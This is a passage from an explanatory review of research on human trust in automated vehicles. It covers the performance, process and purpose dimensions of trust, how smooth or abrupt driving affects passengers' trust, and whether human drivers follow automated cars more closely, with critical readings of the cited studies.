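| Purpose | Whether they were confident in it, could rely on it and found that it did not fail them |

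None of the purpose statements is about what the designers intended. On the third drive, the car told drivers at short notice to take over on a curve. A driver who then disagreed with the purpose statement that the automation never failed her was complaining about its performance, but her answer lowered the score for purpose. The performance statements measured usefulness more than reliability. Jieun Lee and colleagues advised caution because the number of statements differed between dimensions.

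Drivers also rated their overall trust in the automation from 0 to 100. Women gave an average of 73 and men 62, yet the two groups did not differ on the three dimensions. The overall rating may have measured something that the three dimensions did not, but the gap was barely significant, so it may equally have been due to chance.

### One general impression?

People may form a single impression of a machine and base all their answers about trust on that impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. A user who enjoys her car's smooth ride might then agree that she understands its software, even though she has never thought about the software.

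Some of the evidence fits this objection. Chancey and Handley's study measured how consistently people answered its questionnaire, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The three parts scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.93, and the whole questionnaire scored 0.97. Longer questionnaires tend to score higher, but 0.97 would be hard to reach if the three parts had little in common. Yamani and colleagues' main analysis also placed a general trust factor above the three dimensions, which is compatible with an overall impression that affects every answer.

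Researchers studying trust in institutions have met the same difficulty. *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains* reports surveys in which models with separate factors fitted people's answers best. Adding a general factor above the separate ones also tended to work better than merging them. But the positive judgements, such as trusting an institution and thinking it trustworthy, were hard to tell apart statistically. People may have both a general impression and more specific opinions, with the general impression shaping much of how they answer.

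The best reply to the objection is that events sometimes change one rating and not another, as Lee and Moray's result shows most clearly. In one of the experiments that Yamani and colleagues reanalysed, a visually harder tracking task lowered ratings of the alarm's performance and process but not of its purpose. If the ratings reflected only a general impression, all three should have fallen.

That experiment has two weaknesses as a reply. Ratings dropped significantly on two scales and not on the third, but the third drop may have been only slightly smaller, so the result does not establish that the scales responded differently. The harder task also did not change the alarm's reliability, so the performance ratings partly reflected how busy the students were.

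The three dimensions are unlikely to separate cleanly, because Lee and See expected people to infer one from another. Ratings of the three should therefore be correlated even if the dimensions are distinct. This means that correlated ratings don't refute the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test. A high correlation might come from reasonable inferences or from a halo effect, and researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire given once.

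An experiment could help show whether purpose can be measured separately. Two groups could ride in identical cars on the same route, with one group told beforehand that the manufacturer tuned the brakes to protect passengers with little regard for traffic behind. If that group's purpose ratings fell sooner and further than its performance and process ratings, a general impression of the car would not explain the results well. For now, the case for separating performance from process is stronger than the case for separating purpose from either.

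### Understanding in real work

In most laboratory experiments, students use a machine for a few hours. Workers with years of experience may base their trust on different things than these students do. In a field study published in 2018, researchers watched 21 British railway signallers who had each used an automatic route-setting system for trains for at least five years. An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system's reliability, competence, understandability and other qualities.

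The researchers compared signallers who often overrode the automation with those who seldom did, controlling for workstation. Those who seldom intervened agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for overall trust and for one statement each on feedback, predictability, reliability and faith. The groups did not differ on any of the three statements about competence. By contrast, Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* had found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

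Understanding is part of the process dimension, so the signallers' answers suggest that process matters more once people know a machine well. The researchers proposed that safety-critical systems are always fairly reliable, so differences in trust come from how well people understand them. The same may be true of an automated car that someone has used every day for years.

However, all the signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions. This shared belief could not separate the groups, but it may explain why nearly all the signallers left the system switched on. The comparison was also small, with eight signallers in the low-intervention group and five in the high one. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. If there were no real relationships, about three of these would be significant by chance at the usual threshold.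 Nine were significant, so the overall pattern is probably real, but the result for any single statement could be due to chance. The study also cannot rule out that signallers who intervene less come to understand the automation better because they see more of what it does.

### What behaviour and the body can reveal

Measuring behaviour avoids the problem of users giving the same answer to every question, but a single action can have many causes. A driver may take over before a junction because she remembers a late stop there, believes that the software handles junctions badly or has read that the car is only for motorways.

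Behaviour also depends on more than trust. In John D. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), a statistical model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how operators used three automatic controllers, but only when it included their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases as well as their trust. One of the signallers was observed twice at the same workstation, on days when the trains were reportedly running smoothly, and intervened far more on one day than on the other. An observer who inferred his trust from a single visit could have judged it high or low, depending on the day.

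Tracking where people look has similar limits. John D. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, which makes monitoring a plausible sign of distrust. Among the signallers, however, the amount of monitoring was unrelated to any of the trust ratings. They spent an average of nearly half their time monitoring, and some may have regarded it simply as part of the job.

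Physiological measures, such as heart rate and sweating, can detect a reaction that a user doesn't report or hasn't noticed. Researchers can also record them throughout a drive without interrupting her, so they may be able to identify the moment when a hard stop alarms her. But her heart may race because she doubts the car, because the stop startled her or because she is late. Even if doubt is the cause, researchers can't tell from her pulse whether she doubts the car's sensors or its manufacturer's priorities.

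Measures of behaviour and physiology can still help to isolate a dimension if researchers vary only what people know. If people who have read how the software detects pedestrians watch the road less than others, the information about process must have caused the difference. But it may have done so by raising their expectations of performance, so researchers would still need ratings to find out how the information changed behaviour.

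The same approach would suit a driver following an automated car. The existing questionnaires make little sense for him because he can hardly say whether the automation improves his performance or is easy to use. Researchers could instead have the car ahead drive identically with and without a sign marking it as automated. A change in his time headway would then come from his beliefs about automated cars.

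## How does smooth or abrupt driving change the trust of people inside the vehicle?

An automated car's movements constantly give its user evidence about the car. Researchers call the pattern of these movements its driving style, and they usually compare a smooth style (labelled defensive, careful or passive) with an abrupt one (labelled aggressive or sporty). In most of their experiments, people trusted the smooth car more. But smoothness alone is not enough for trust, because people also judge whether a movement suited the situation.

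### From a jolt to a judgment

Suppose the car brakes so hard that the user's seat belt tightens. She feels the jolt, then looks up and compares the braking with what the road seems to require. Such hard braking makes sense if a child has run out, but not if the car is stopping for a light that has been red for the last 200 metres. From this comparison, she may infer that the car reacts late (performance), that its software handles traffic lights badly (process) or that its makers cared little about passengers (purpose).

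Passengers can draw conclusions from abrupt driving very quickly. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert warned that passengers may perceive harsh braking as a loss of control.

The best evidence that people compare the car's motion with the scene comes from Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. They drove 32 people along a winding rural road in a simulator whose cabin moved with the virtual car. (Ten others dropped out with motion sickness, so the people most sensitive to abrupt driving may be missing from the results.) Each person experienced four styles, in clear weather and in rain:

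- The passive car accelerated and cornered gently, and moved aside for oncoming lorries.
- The "rail" car kept to the centre of its lane.
- The sporty car cut corners and accelerated hardest.
- The fourth car replayed the participant's own driving, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

The sporty car drove the same way in clear weather and in rain, but people rated its ability to assess the situation lower in rain (3.03 out of 5, compared with 3.47). They also found it less comfortable and less predictable in the rain. They seemed to expect more caution on a wet road.

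People can react to a mismatch without consciously noticing it. When a lorry approached, participants became less relaxed in the rail car but stayed about as relaxed in the passive car, which moved over. Yet only 15 percent said afterwards that they had noticed clear differences in how the cars responded to oncoming traffic. This fits Lee and See's view that people often feel something is wrong before they can explain it.

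### Seeing the reason for a stop

If users judge braking by what they can see around the vehicle, the same hard stop could raise trust when its cause is visible and lower it when the cause is hidden. To test this properly, researchers would have to repeat an identical stop and let only half the users see the reason for it. Existing experiments come close but don't quite do this.

*Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 18 people rode around a Swedish test track in a Volvo that they believed was driving itself, though a test driver was controlling it from the back seat. Everyone experienced a defensive and an aggressive driving style. The defensive car slowed down at 0.10 to 0.13 g and the aggressive one at 0.17 to 0.32 g (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, about 9.8 m/s²). From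 80 km/h, a car braking steadily at 0.13 g needs about 17 seconds and 190 metres to stop, compared with about 7 seconds and 80 metres at 0.32 g. Riders therefore found out much sooner that the defensive car was going to stop.

*Trust in what?* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2021), a second analysis of the experiment, compared people's reactions in seven traffic situations. In one, a pedestrian was waiting at a zebra crossing. The aggressive car stopped completely, while the defensive one tried to keep rolling. Some participants saw the full stop as consideration for the pedestrian and said it increased their trust.

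Ekman and colleagues concluded from these comments that people found the aggressive style more trustworthy at the crossing, but the ratings participants gave on the spot don't support this. The median was 5 out of 7 for the aggressive car and 6 for the defensive one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The defensive car had also crossed the centre line after the stop, which participants held against it. So a firm stop for an obvious reason can raise some people's trust, but the experiment does not show that it raises trust on average.

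Abrupt braking can make passengers uncomfortable even when the car has a good reason to brake. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), passengers continuously rated their comfort while a car drove calmly or dynamically, with or without a pedestrian. The pedestrian did not affect the lowest comfort rating when the car drove calmly, but led to the worst discomfort in the study when it drove dynamically. Some passengers said they trusted the calm car more after it had braked in good time. Hard braking for a pedestrian may suggest that the car detected the person late, which is a more serious fault than an uncomfortable ride.

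In *Driving Style*, Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) had 43 people ride in small driverless pods through an indoor model of a town centre, where two-metre-high partitions blocked the view at junctions. For one group, the pods slowed down and edged out at every junction, as a human driver would. For the other, the pods drove as if they were sharing their positions by radio, going straight through clear junctions and otherwise stopping for a pod that the passenger could not yet see.

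Some passengers in the second group worked out that the pod must have had information about the other vehicle. One was puzzled because the pod had stopped for something it seemed unable to detect. Another felt uneasy when the pod did not stop, because a human driver would have checked the junction first. Smooth driving can therefore be unsettling if users do not know what makes it safe. Users do not have to see the cause of a manoeuvre, provided that they understand how the car could have detected it, which is information about process.

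Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Over four trips, it rose from 59 to 67 among riders in the pods that edged out and from 63 to 69 among the other riders, on a scale from 12 to 84. But the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed, so the result is weak evidence that riders trusted the two styles equally.

### How much difference does style make?

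On the Swedish test track, the median trust rating was 6 for the defensive style and 5 for the aggressive one. The difference was statistically significant in three of the seven situations: stopping at a red light, stopping at a barrier and passing a cyclist. Participants could see the red light from far away and expected the car to slow gradually, so late braking was unnecessary. When passing the cyclist, the defensive car moved out earlier and left more room, which participants saw as respectful.

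Neither driving style helped when the car overtook another vehicle without a clear view of the road ahead. Participants doubted that it should be overtaking at all. The aggressive car felt twitchy, but the defensive one was so slow that it kept them in danger in the oncoming lane for longer.

These results come from only 18 people, and the order in which they experienced the two styles affected their ratings in three situations. A much larger study found a bigger difference. Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, showed 204 Chinese drivers simulated videos of automated cars in six situations, such as following another car and yielding to pedestrians. Among careful drivers who already had high trust in automated cars, trust was about 6 out of 7 for the careful car and about 4 for the aggressive one.

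The participants watched videos and couldn't feel the car move, so people can evidently lose trust in an abrupt car just by seeing how it drives. But they watched the two versions of each situation one after the other, which probably drew attention to the contrast. In some situations the cars also made different decisions. At a flashing green light, for example, the careful car stopped and the aggressive one drove on. Part of the difference in trust may therefore come from what people thought of the decisions rather than from how smoothly the cars carried them out.

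### Do people trust a car that drives as they do?

Designers often assume that people want an automated car to drive like them. In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang (2021) found some support for this. They used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers. In a simulator, half of each group rode in an aggressive automated car and half in a defensive one. The cars could handle every situation, but participants could take over at any time.

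| Driver's own style | Car's style | Trust (1 to 7) | Comfort (0 to 8) | Average number of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 5.88 | 6.50 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive | Defensive | 5.00 | 5.75 | 2.75 |
| Defensive | Aggressive | 4.75 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Defensive | Defensive | 6.13 | 6.63 | 1.00 |

Both groups gave higher ratings to the car that matched their own style, but the difference in trust was significant only for the defensive drivers. Each row of the table represents just eight people. The aggressive car also averaged about 84 km/h where the limit was 72 km/h, so the defensive drivers may have objected to its speeding as much as to its braking.

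In the larger video study, both careful and aggressive drivers trusted the careful car more, although the gap was about a third smaller for the aggressive drivers. This contradicts the idea that aggressive drivers trust an aggressive car more. One possible reason the results differ is that Ma and Zhang chose people with extreme scores, while Chen and colleagues divided all their participants into two groups. Another is that people watching a short video do not have to put up with a slow journey.

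Haselberger's experiment tested most directly whether matching a person's driving style affects trust, because one of its cars reproduced each participant's own driving. Participants rated their trust in this replay at 3.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for the passive car. Only 18 percent clearly recognised the driving as their own. People may want a car to drive the way they think they drive, which could be gentler than the way they really drive.

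People also choose gentler driving when they can adjust the car themselves. In Shah, Weber and Luedtke's (2026) *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 people drove along a simulated motorway and then set up an automated car to suit them. They made the car drive more slowly and smoothly than they had, stay closer to the centre of its lane and keep a longer time headway. People accept harder braking from themselves than from a machine, perhaps because drivers know when they are about to brake and can brace themselves. The study did not measure trust, so the participants may simply have wanted a more pleasant ride.

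Trust may also affect which driving style people prefer. *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 36 participants, those who trusted automated cars more preferred a more aggressive style and attempted fewer takeovers. If people come to accept brisker driving as their trust grows, they may prefer a different style after many rides than on their first. Oliveira and colleagues proposed that automated vehicles should drive cautiously at first and become more assertive as their users get used to them.

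### Why comfort is not trust

Comfort is how pleasant or tense the ride feels, while trust concerns whether the car will serve the user's goals. One participant on the Swedish test track distinguished the two when the car overtook without a clear view: "I feel trust but didn't feel that it was especially comfortable." Conversely, a user may enjoy a gentle ride on a sunny day but not trust the car in fog.

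Comfort and trust usually fall together when driving becomes very abrupt. In Haselberger's simulator study, the sporty car scored lowest for both. But the passive car was significantly more comfortable than the rail car (8.40 against 7.92 out of 10), while trust in them was almost the same (3.95 and 3.89 out of 5). Once driving is reasonably gentle, making it gentler may improve comfort without increasing trust much.

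This distinction matters when researchers infer trust from what people do. In another simulator experiment, participants could press the pedals of a fully automated car to show they were dissatisfied with how it handled a junction. Aggressive driving made them press the brake more often and harder, and conservative driving had the same effect on their use of the accelerator. The researchers treated both responses as signs of trust, but a person who presses the accelerator may trust the car completely and only want to arrive sooner.

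Takeovers are an ambiguous sign of distrust for the same reason. Two of Ma and Zhang's aggressive drivers took over the defensive car a total of 12 times on straight road, and one of them made nine of those takeovers. Some participants took over on open road to speed up. Such takeovers look more like impatience than fear that the car will fail.

#### Measuring the body's response

Li, Hu and colleagues looked for signs of distrust in eye movements and brain activity (*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, 2026). Thirteen people monitored an automated car in a simulator while it drove in three styles. The first drive was always smooth and uneventful. The next two, in random order, were an aggressive drive and a hesitant one in which the car crept along, braked too early and stopped for too long.

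Only the aggressive drive significantly lowered reported trust. Compared with the smooth drive, it also lowered ratings of the car's competence by 1.42 points and raised discomfort by 1.85. The hesitant drive lowered competence ratings by 0.50 and raised discomfort by 0.27. This suggests that people forgive excessive caution more easily than abruptness. But the aggressive car also hit the kerb and overshot corners, which are mistakes rather than matters of style. On the Swedish test track, by contrast, both styles were meant to look competent.

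During the aggressive drive, people made fewer large eye movements, as if they were concentrating on the road immediately ahead. During the hesitant drive, the number of times they looked at one spot for more than 0.4 seconds rose from about 115 to 201. Li and colleagues suggested that this might reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions. A simpler explanation is that a car that creeps and makes long stops probably takes longer to complete the route, so people have time for more long looks. The average look was actually shorter than in the smooth drive.

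Scalp electrodes recorded weaker electrical activity over the front of the brain during the aggressive and hesitant drives than during the smooth one. Reported trust hardly changed in the hesitant drive, so the weaker activity is unlikely to be a specific sign of distrust. It could also reflect effort, boredom or the passing of time, since the smooth drive always came first.

Facial expressions may be even less useful. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* reports that software for recognising emotions in faces failed to detect that passengers felt unsafe. The researchers instead predicted comfort from the car's motion and the electrical conductance of passengers' skin, which increases when they sweat. Even a perfect prediction of comfort would not show whether an uncomfortable passenger had stopped trusting the car.

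### Can a smooth ride create overtrust?

How well a car brakes is poor evidence of how well it detects things. If two cars have the same cameras and the same software for recognising pedestrians, but one has better brake control, users will probably trust that car more, perhaps even at night, although it is no better at finding a pedestrian in the dark.

On the test track, driving style hardly affected people's comments about passing an oncoming car on a straight road, because the task required almost nothing of the automation. Ekman and colleagues warned that users who see a car only in such easy situations cannot learn its limits and may come to trust it too much.

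Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, compared users' trust in a small automated car with the judgment of three engineers who were developing it and knew its limits. The engineers rated how reliably the car would handle nine urban situations. Then 62 students and university employees experienced the same situations in a simulator. Each simulation paused just before the car had to act, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that it would handle the situation.

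Users were more confident than the engineers in two situations. At a junction with a crossing lorry, for example, the users' median confidence was 4 and the engineers' was 3. Most users thought the car would easily detect the lorry, but the engineers were less sure. Users were less confident than the engineers in three situations, including a pedestrian crossing, where the users' median was 3 and the engineers' was 4. In the other four, the two groups roughly agreed. Users therefore trusted the car too much in some situations and too little in others, because they misjudged which tasks were hard for it.

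Participants' general trust in automated vehicles also rose slightly during the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7. By then they had watched the car drive along empty streets at a steady 50 km/h but had never seen it handle any of the nine situations, which were the tasks it was most likely to fail.

This makes it plausible that a smooth, uneventful ride can produce overtrust, but the experiment does not establish it, because Walker and colleagues did not compare smooth driving with abrupt driving. The engineers were also estimating the reliability of an unfinished car, so nobody knew its true capability. A better test would give one group a car that drives smoothly and another group a car that drives abruptly but has the same known weaknesses, then ask both groups about situations that expose those weaknesses.

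### Performance, process or purpose?

None of these experiments used a questionnaire designed to measure performance, process and purpose separately. They differ in how much they can reveal about the three dimensions:

| Study | How participants reported trust | Connection with the three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ekman and colleagues | A rating after each situation, then interviews | The researchers linked participants' comments to performance and purpose afterwards |
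| Oliveira and colleagues | Jian's questionnaire, then interviews | The ratings are not divided by dimension, but the interviews touch on process |
| Ma and Zhang; Li and colleagues | Jian's questionnaire | None in the trust ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Four statements after each video | The analysis uses overall trust only |
| Walker and colleagues | Part of Jian's questionnaire, and confidence in each situation | Confidence that the car will cope is close to performance |
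| Haselberger and colleagues | Selected statements from a longer trust questionnaire | Some statements are close to each dimension |

Interviews can reveal reasons that a single rating does not, but researchers still have to classify the answers. *User trust here and now but not necessarily there and then* (Ekman, 2023), a thesis based on four studies of automated cars, buses and delivery robots, concludes that information about performance affected trust most. But Ekman's category of performance includes whether users understood why a vehicle behaved as it did, which Lee and See would count as process. The thesis therefore does not show that performance matters more than process in their sense.

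Haselberger's ratings may separate the dimensions better. Participants gave the passive car 4.16 out of 5 for whether its developers took users' well-being seriously, and gave the sporty car 3.34. The two cars differed only in how they drove, so participants seem to have inferred the developers' priorities from the driving. Lee and See expected people to infer purpose from behaviour in this way. But the sporty car also scored lowest for reliability and overall trust, so a general dislike of it could also explain its lower score for developers' concern.

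The ratings of the passive and rail cars are harder to explain by people's general impression of each car. The rail car scored slightly higher for reliability (4.16 against 4.07), which could be due to chance, but the passive car scored significantly higher for assessing the situation (4.19 against 3.94). This makes sense if people judged reliability by how steadily each car drove, and situation assessment by whether it responded to oncoming lorries.

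## Do human drivers follow an automated vehicle more closely when they trust it?

The driver behind an automated car sees some of the movements that its user feels, and may also judge the car by them. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) claim in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that Lee and See's framework explains why this driver may follow an automated vehicle closely after watching it drive smoothly, but keep an excessive headway after seeing it stop abruptly.

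Lee and See did not report that human drivers follow an automated vehicle more closely when they trust it. Rahmani and colleagues applied Lee and See's theory to this case in a survey of traffic simulation methods, but they cited no experiment in support. They hoped that simulated drivers would behave more realistically if their trust could change, and acknowledged that trust is hard to measure on a large scale.

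Anyone who simulates human drivers following automated cars has to decide how much room the drivers leave. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) knew of only two earlier simulations in which people followed automated cars differently from human-driven ones. In one, drivers stayed 2.4 seconds behind automated cars and 1.8 seconds behind human-driven cars. In the other, they left up to 10 m of extra space behind automated cars. Neither simulation was based on evidence that real drivers do this.

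### What each dimension predicts

Rahmani and colleagues predicted that drivers would adjust their distance from an automated car according to its performance. A driver who sees the car ahead stop on an open road for no visible reason learns that it can stop without warning. A driver who expects this to happen again would leave a longer gap, but would accept a shorter one after an hour of smooth driving.

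Information about process would let the following driver choose where to leave a longer gap. If he has read that this model misclassifies the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle, he can drop back before each bridge and close up after it. A driver who doesn't know why the vehicle brakes has to keep the longer gap everywhere. Two drivers could therefore have the same average headway on a road with many bridges but change it in different places.

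A driver's beliefs about the purpose of an automated car could lead him to follow it more or less closely. If he thinks its makers wanted a cautious car that never speeds, it may seem safe to follow. If he thinks they wanted it to protect its passengers whatever happened to the traffic behind, he may stay back. Either belief could affect his headway before he has seen the car do anything, provided he can tell it is automated.

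Smooth driving and an abrupt stop are both information about performance, so Rahmani and colleagues' example would fit any theory in which drivers learn from what a car does. To support the three-part framework in particular, researchers would have to find that headway also changes with what drivers know about how the car works or why it was built.

### Does the driver behind depend on the car ahead?

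Lee and See's concept of trust may not apply to a driver following an automated vehicle, because it requires dependence and he has delegated nothing to the vehicle. He steers, brakes and chooses his own distance. One could say that he only predicts what the vehicle will do, as he predicts where a wet road will be slippery, and that such prediction is not trust.

However, a driver who closes the gap makes himself dependent on the car ahead. At motorway speed, he can stop in time from five seconds behind whatever that car does, but from half a second behind he is safe only if it does not brake hard. His headway therefore measures how much he is willing to risk on the other car's behaviour. This is closer to Mayer et al.'s idea of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable, than to Lee and See's.

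If trust matters because drivers depend on the automated car, it should matter more when a driver is in front of the car than when he is behind it. A driver who follows can protect himself, but one who pulls out in front needs the automated car to slow down for him.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, studied both positions. Eighteen men drove their own cars along a straight 3 km road in the Netherlands and met a Toyota Prius on every run. The Prius looked ordinary on some runs, and on others it had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver always drove it by hand at the same speeds, but held the wheel low when the car was supposed to look self-driving.

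Each run had three parts. The participant first waited at the roadside and signalled by hand the last moment at which he would pull out in front of the approaching Prius, but he did not pull out. He then followed the Prius for about a minute at 60 km/h. Finally, it slowed down, and he usually overtook it.

The "Self-driving" sticker did not reliably change how closely the men followed. About half kept a longer headway behind the supposedly automated car, and half kept a shorter one. But they were willing to pull out into significantly smaller gaps in front of it.

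Before the last three runs with the "automated" Prius, some participants read that it drove very safely and could fully detect its surroundings. Others read that it sometimes failed to detect them. The average gap that the first group would accept fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. They also left 1.3 seconds when they moved back in after overtaking, compared with 1.7 seconds on runs without information. Their average trust rating rose from 7.9 to 8.4.

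The unfavourable description had no significant effect on trust or driving. Participants explained that a person in the Prius could take over, and that the road was too simple for the automation to fail. They evidently took the person and the road into account, not just the software.

Soni and colleagues explained the pattern in terms of control. The participant was responsible for keeping a safe distance when he was behind the Prius, but expected the Prius to do so when he was in front of it. Their results suggest that Lee and See's condition of dependence matters on the road, because people changed their behaviour where they needed the other car to act.

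The evidence on following is weaker than the evidence on pulling out. Each satellite receiver could be off by 4 m, or about a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so the experiment could easily have missed a small change in headway. The men were also an unusual group, since 12 of the 18 had a master's degree or doctorate.

*Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* reports two simulator experiments in which participants drove towards intersections that another vehicle was also approaching. The researchers varied whether participants believed the other vehicle had automatic emergency braking, which stops a vehicle when a collision is imminent. Participants braked just as often when they believed it did, but they started later. In the second experiment, with novice drivers, the delay appeared only when trust in the braking system was higher.

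Trust in another vehicle's automation can clearly change how a driver protects himself. But the other vehicle's braking, which might save him at an intersection, is the main danger when he is following it.

### When drivers can recognise the automated car

The best-known evidence that trust shortens headway comes from *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Ten drivers each made 14 runs behind an automated or a human-driven car at speeds of up to 60 km/h. When the automated car looked like any other, the drivers followed both in much the same way. When they could recognise it, some followed it more closely than they followed the human-driven car, some kept further back, and others made no distinction. Zhao and colleagues called the first group believers and the second skeptics.

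The experiment does not show that people with more trust in automated cars follow them more closely, although later researchers, including Reddy and colleagues, have cited it as evidence of this. Zhao and colleagues formed the groups with an algorithm that sorted people by how they drove behind each car, not by what they said about their trust. A believer was by definition someone who followed the automated car more closely, so the experiment could not have found otherwise. The same method could have divided the drivers on the Dutch road, even though their average headway did not change.

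The comparison between the recognisable and unrecognisable car is more informative because it suggests that drivers were responding to a belief about automation and not just to the car's movements. This is tentative because there were only ten drivers, and the belief could be something other than trust. For example, a driver might follow more closely out of curiosity, to get a better look at the sensors.

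Reddy and colleagues came closer to testing this because they asked people about their trust before the experiment. They had 47 people drive in a simulator in Delft, and separately varied whether the other vehicles looked automated and whether those vehicles drove in an automated or a human style. Vehicles with the automated style kept strictly to the speed limit and to constant headways, while those with the human style slightly exceeded the limit and varied their headways.

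Participants met these vehicles on motorway ramps and at intersections, then followed one for several minutes on a single-lane road. There, the car ahead differed only in appearance, so any effect of driving style had to come from what participants had learned earlier in the drive. Rahmani and colleagues' claim concerns a similar situation, but it compares smooth and abrupt braking, whereas this study compared strict and relaxed driving.

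Instead of comparing headways directly, Reddy and colleagues fitted a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to each drive. In this model, a driver aims for a gap of

*s\** = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* ÷ (2√(*ab*))

Here *s*₀ is the gap the driver leaves at a standstill, *v* is his speed and *T* is the time gap he considers safe. Δ*v* is how fast he is closing on the car ahead, *a* is his maximum acceleration, and *b* is the deceleration he finds comfortable. When both cars travel at the same speed, the last term is zero. A driver with a standstill gap of 7 m and a time gap of 1.5 seconds would then aim to stay about 28 m behind the car ahead at 50 km/h.

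When the car ahead looked automated, participants' standstill gap was 1.3 to 1.6 m shorter, depending on the version of the model. Their time gap did not change reliably with the car's appearance or its earlier driving style. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.5 m in only about a tenth of a second.

Reddy and colleagues concluded that drivers keep shorter time headways behind automated cars. The median time gap was 0.45 seconds shorter when the car looked and had driven like an automated car than when it looked and had driven like a human-driven one. But no difference between any two conditions remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

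The results for trust are weaker still. In one version of the model, the more participants trusted automated cars, the more they shortened their standstill gap when the car looked automated. This effect was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it was not significant in the other version (p = 0.17). Trust did not detectably change how a car's automated appearance affected the time gap.

Participants with more trust in automated cars tended to leave a shorter time gap behind the car ahead, by around half a second for each unit on the trust score. However, this estimate is for following a car that looked and drove like a human-driven one, and it may be due to chance. If the association is real, it may be because people who say they trust automated cars follow all cars closely.

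Age and practice had stronger effects. Participants over 70 left about 4 m more space at a standstill than the youngest group and kept a time gap about a second longer. People left at least 2 m less space at a standstill on their second drive than on their first, whatever was in front of them.

Recognising a car as automated may affect how much time gaps vary between drivers, even if it does not change the average gap. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, time gaps were more alike when the car looked and had driven like an automated one than when it had a human appearance. *Characterizing Human--Automated Vehicle Interactions* also describes less uncertainty in drivers' behaviour when they follow an automated vehicle. Perhaps drivers have similar expectations of automated cars but different habits when following other people. The survey's claim implies that their expectations of automated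 cars would differ, since some drivers will have seen more abrupt stops than others.

### When the car ahead is easier to follow

Drivers may also follow an automated car more closely without knowing that it is automated. Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, ran experiments with Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt. (Rahmati and Rahmani are different researchers.) Nine drivers kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind the car's automated driving than behind human driving. A later analysis of the same experiment found that their speed varied about 19 percent less and their acceleration about 24 percent less.

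According to Reddy and colleagues, these drivers could not recognise the car as automated, so their opinion of automation cannot explain the difference. A short gap is easier to hold behind a car that keeps a steady speed, because the driver has fewer changes to react to. Alternatively, the drivers may have come to trust this particular car because it drove smoothly. That would match the first half of Rahmani and colleagues' claim, but we cannot tell from a shorter headway alone whether the drivers felt more trust or had less work to do.

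The surrounding traffic can have a larger effect than the car directly ahead. Reddy and colleagues described a simulator study by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij in which participants drove among automated cars they could not recognise. These cars followed one another closely and reacted quickly. As their share of the traffic rose from 0% to 50% to 100%, participants' median headway fell from 2.09 to 1.70 to 1.35 seconds. Participants may have copied the cars around them or adapted to a steadier flow, but they had no reason to think any of the cars were automated.

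In another simulator study, by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, the automated cars kept long gaps and could not be recognised as automated. Participants' average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main motorway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds near the on-ramps, where congestion may have forced them closer together. The direction of the change therefore depended on which stretch of road was measured.

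Data from real roads avoid the artificiality of a simulator but don't show why people follow as closely as they do. Wen, Cui and Jian, whose results Reddy and colleagues also reported, analysed public data from Waymo, which operates automated cars in American cities. Drivers stayed an average of 2.23 seconds behind Waymo's cars and 2.38 seconds behind other human drivers. We would expect a shorter gap if drivers trusted Waymo's cars more. But the cars also look unusual and drive differently, and nobody asked the people behind them what they thought.

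### When the vehicle ahead is a truck

Average headway can change without any driver behaving differently. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway where automated trucks made up between 20 and 80 percent of the other vehicles. When the share was 20 percent, people spent 28.5 percent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. When it was 80 percent, they spent 18.1 percent.

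Drivers did not seem to grow warier as they met more automation. When Chen and colleagues separated the time people spent behind cars from the time they spent behind trucks, the gaps behind either type of vehicle did not change significantly as the number of trucks increased. But people kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and they spent 48 percent of their following time behind trucks when the share of trucks was highest, compared with 8 percent when it was lowest.

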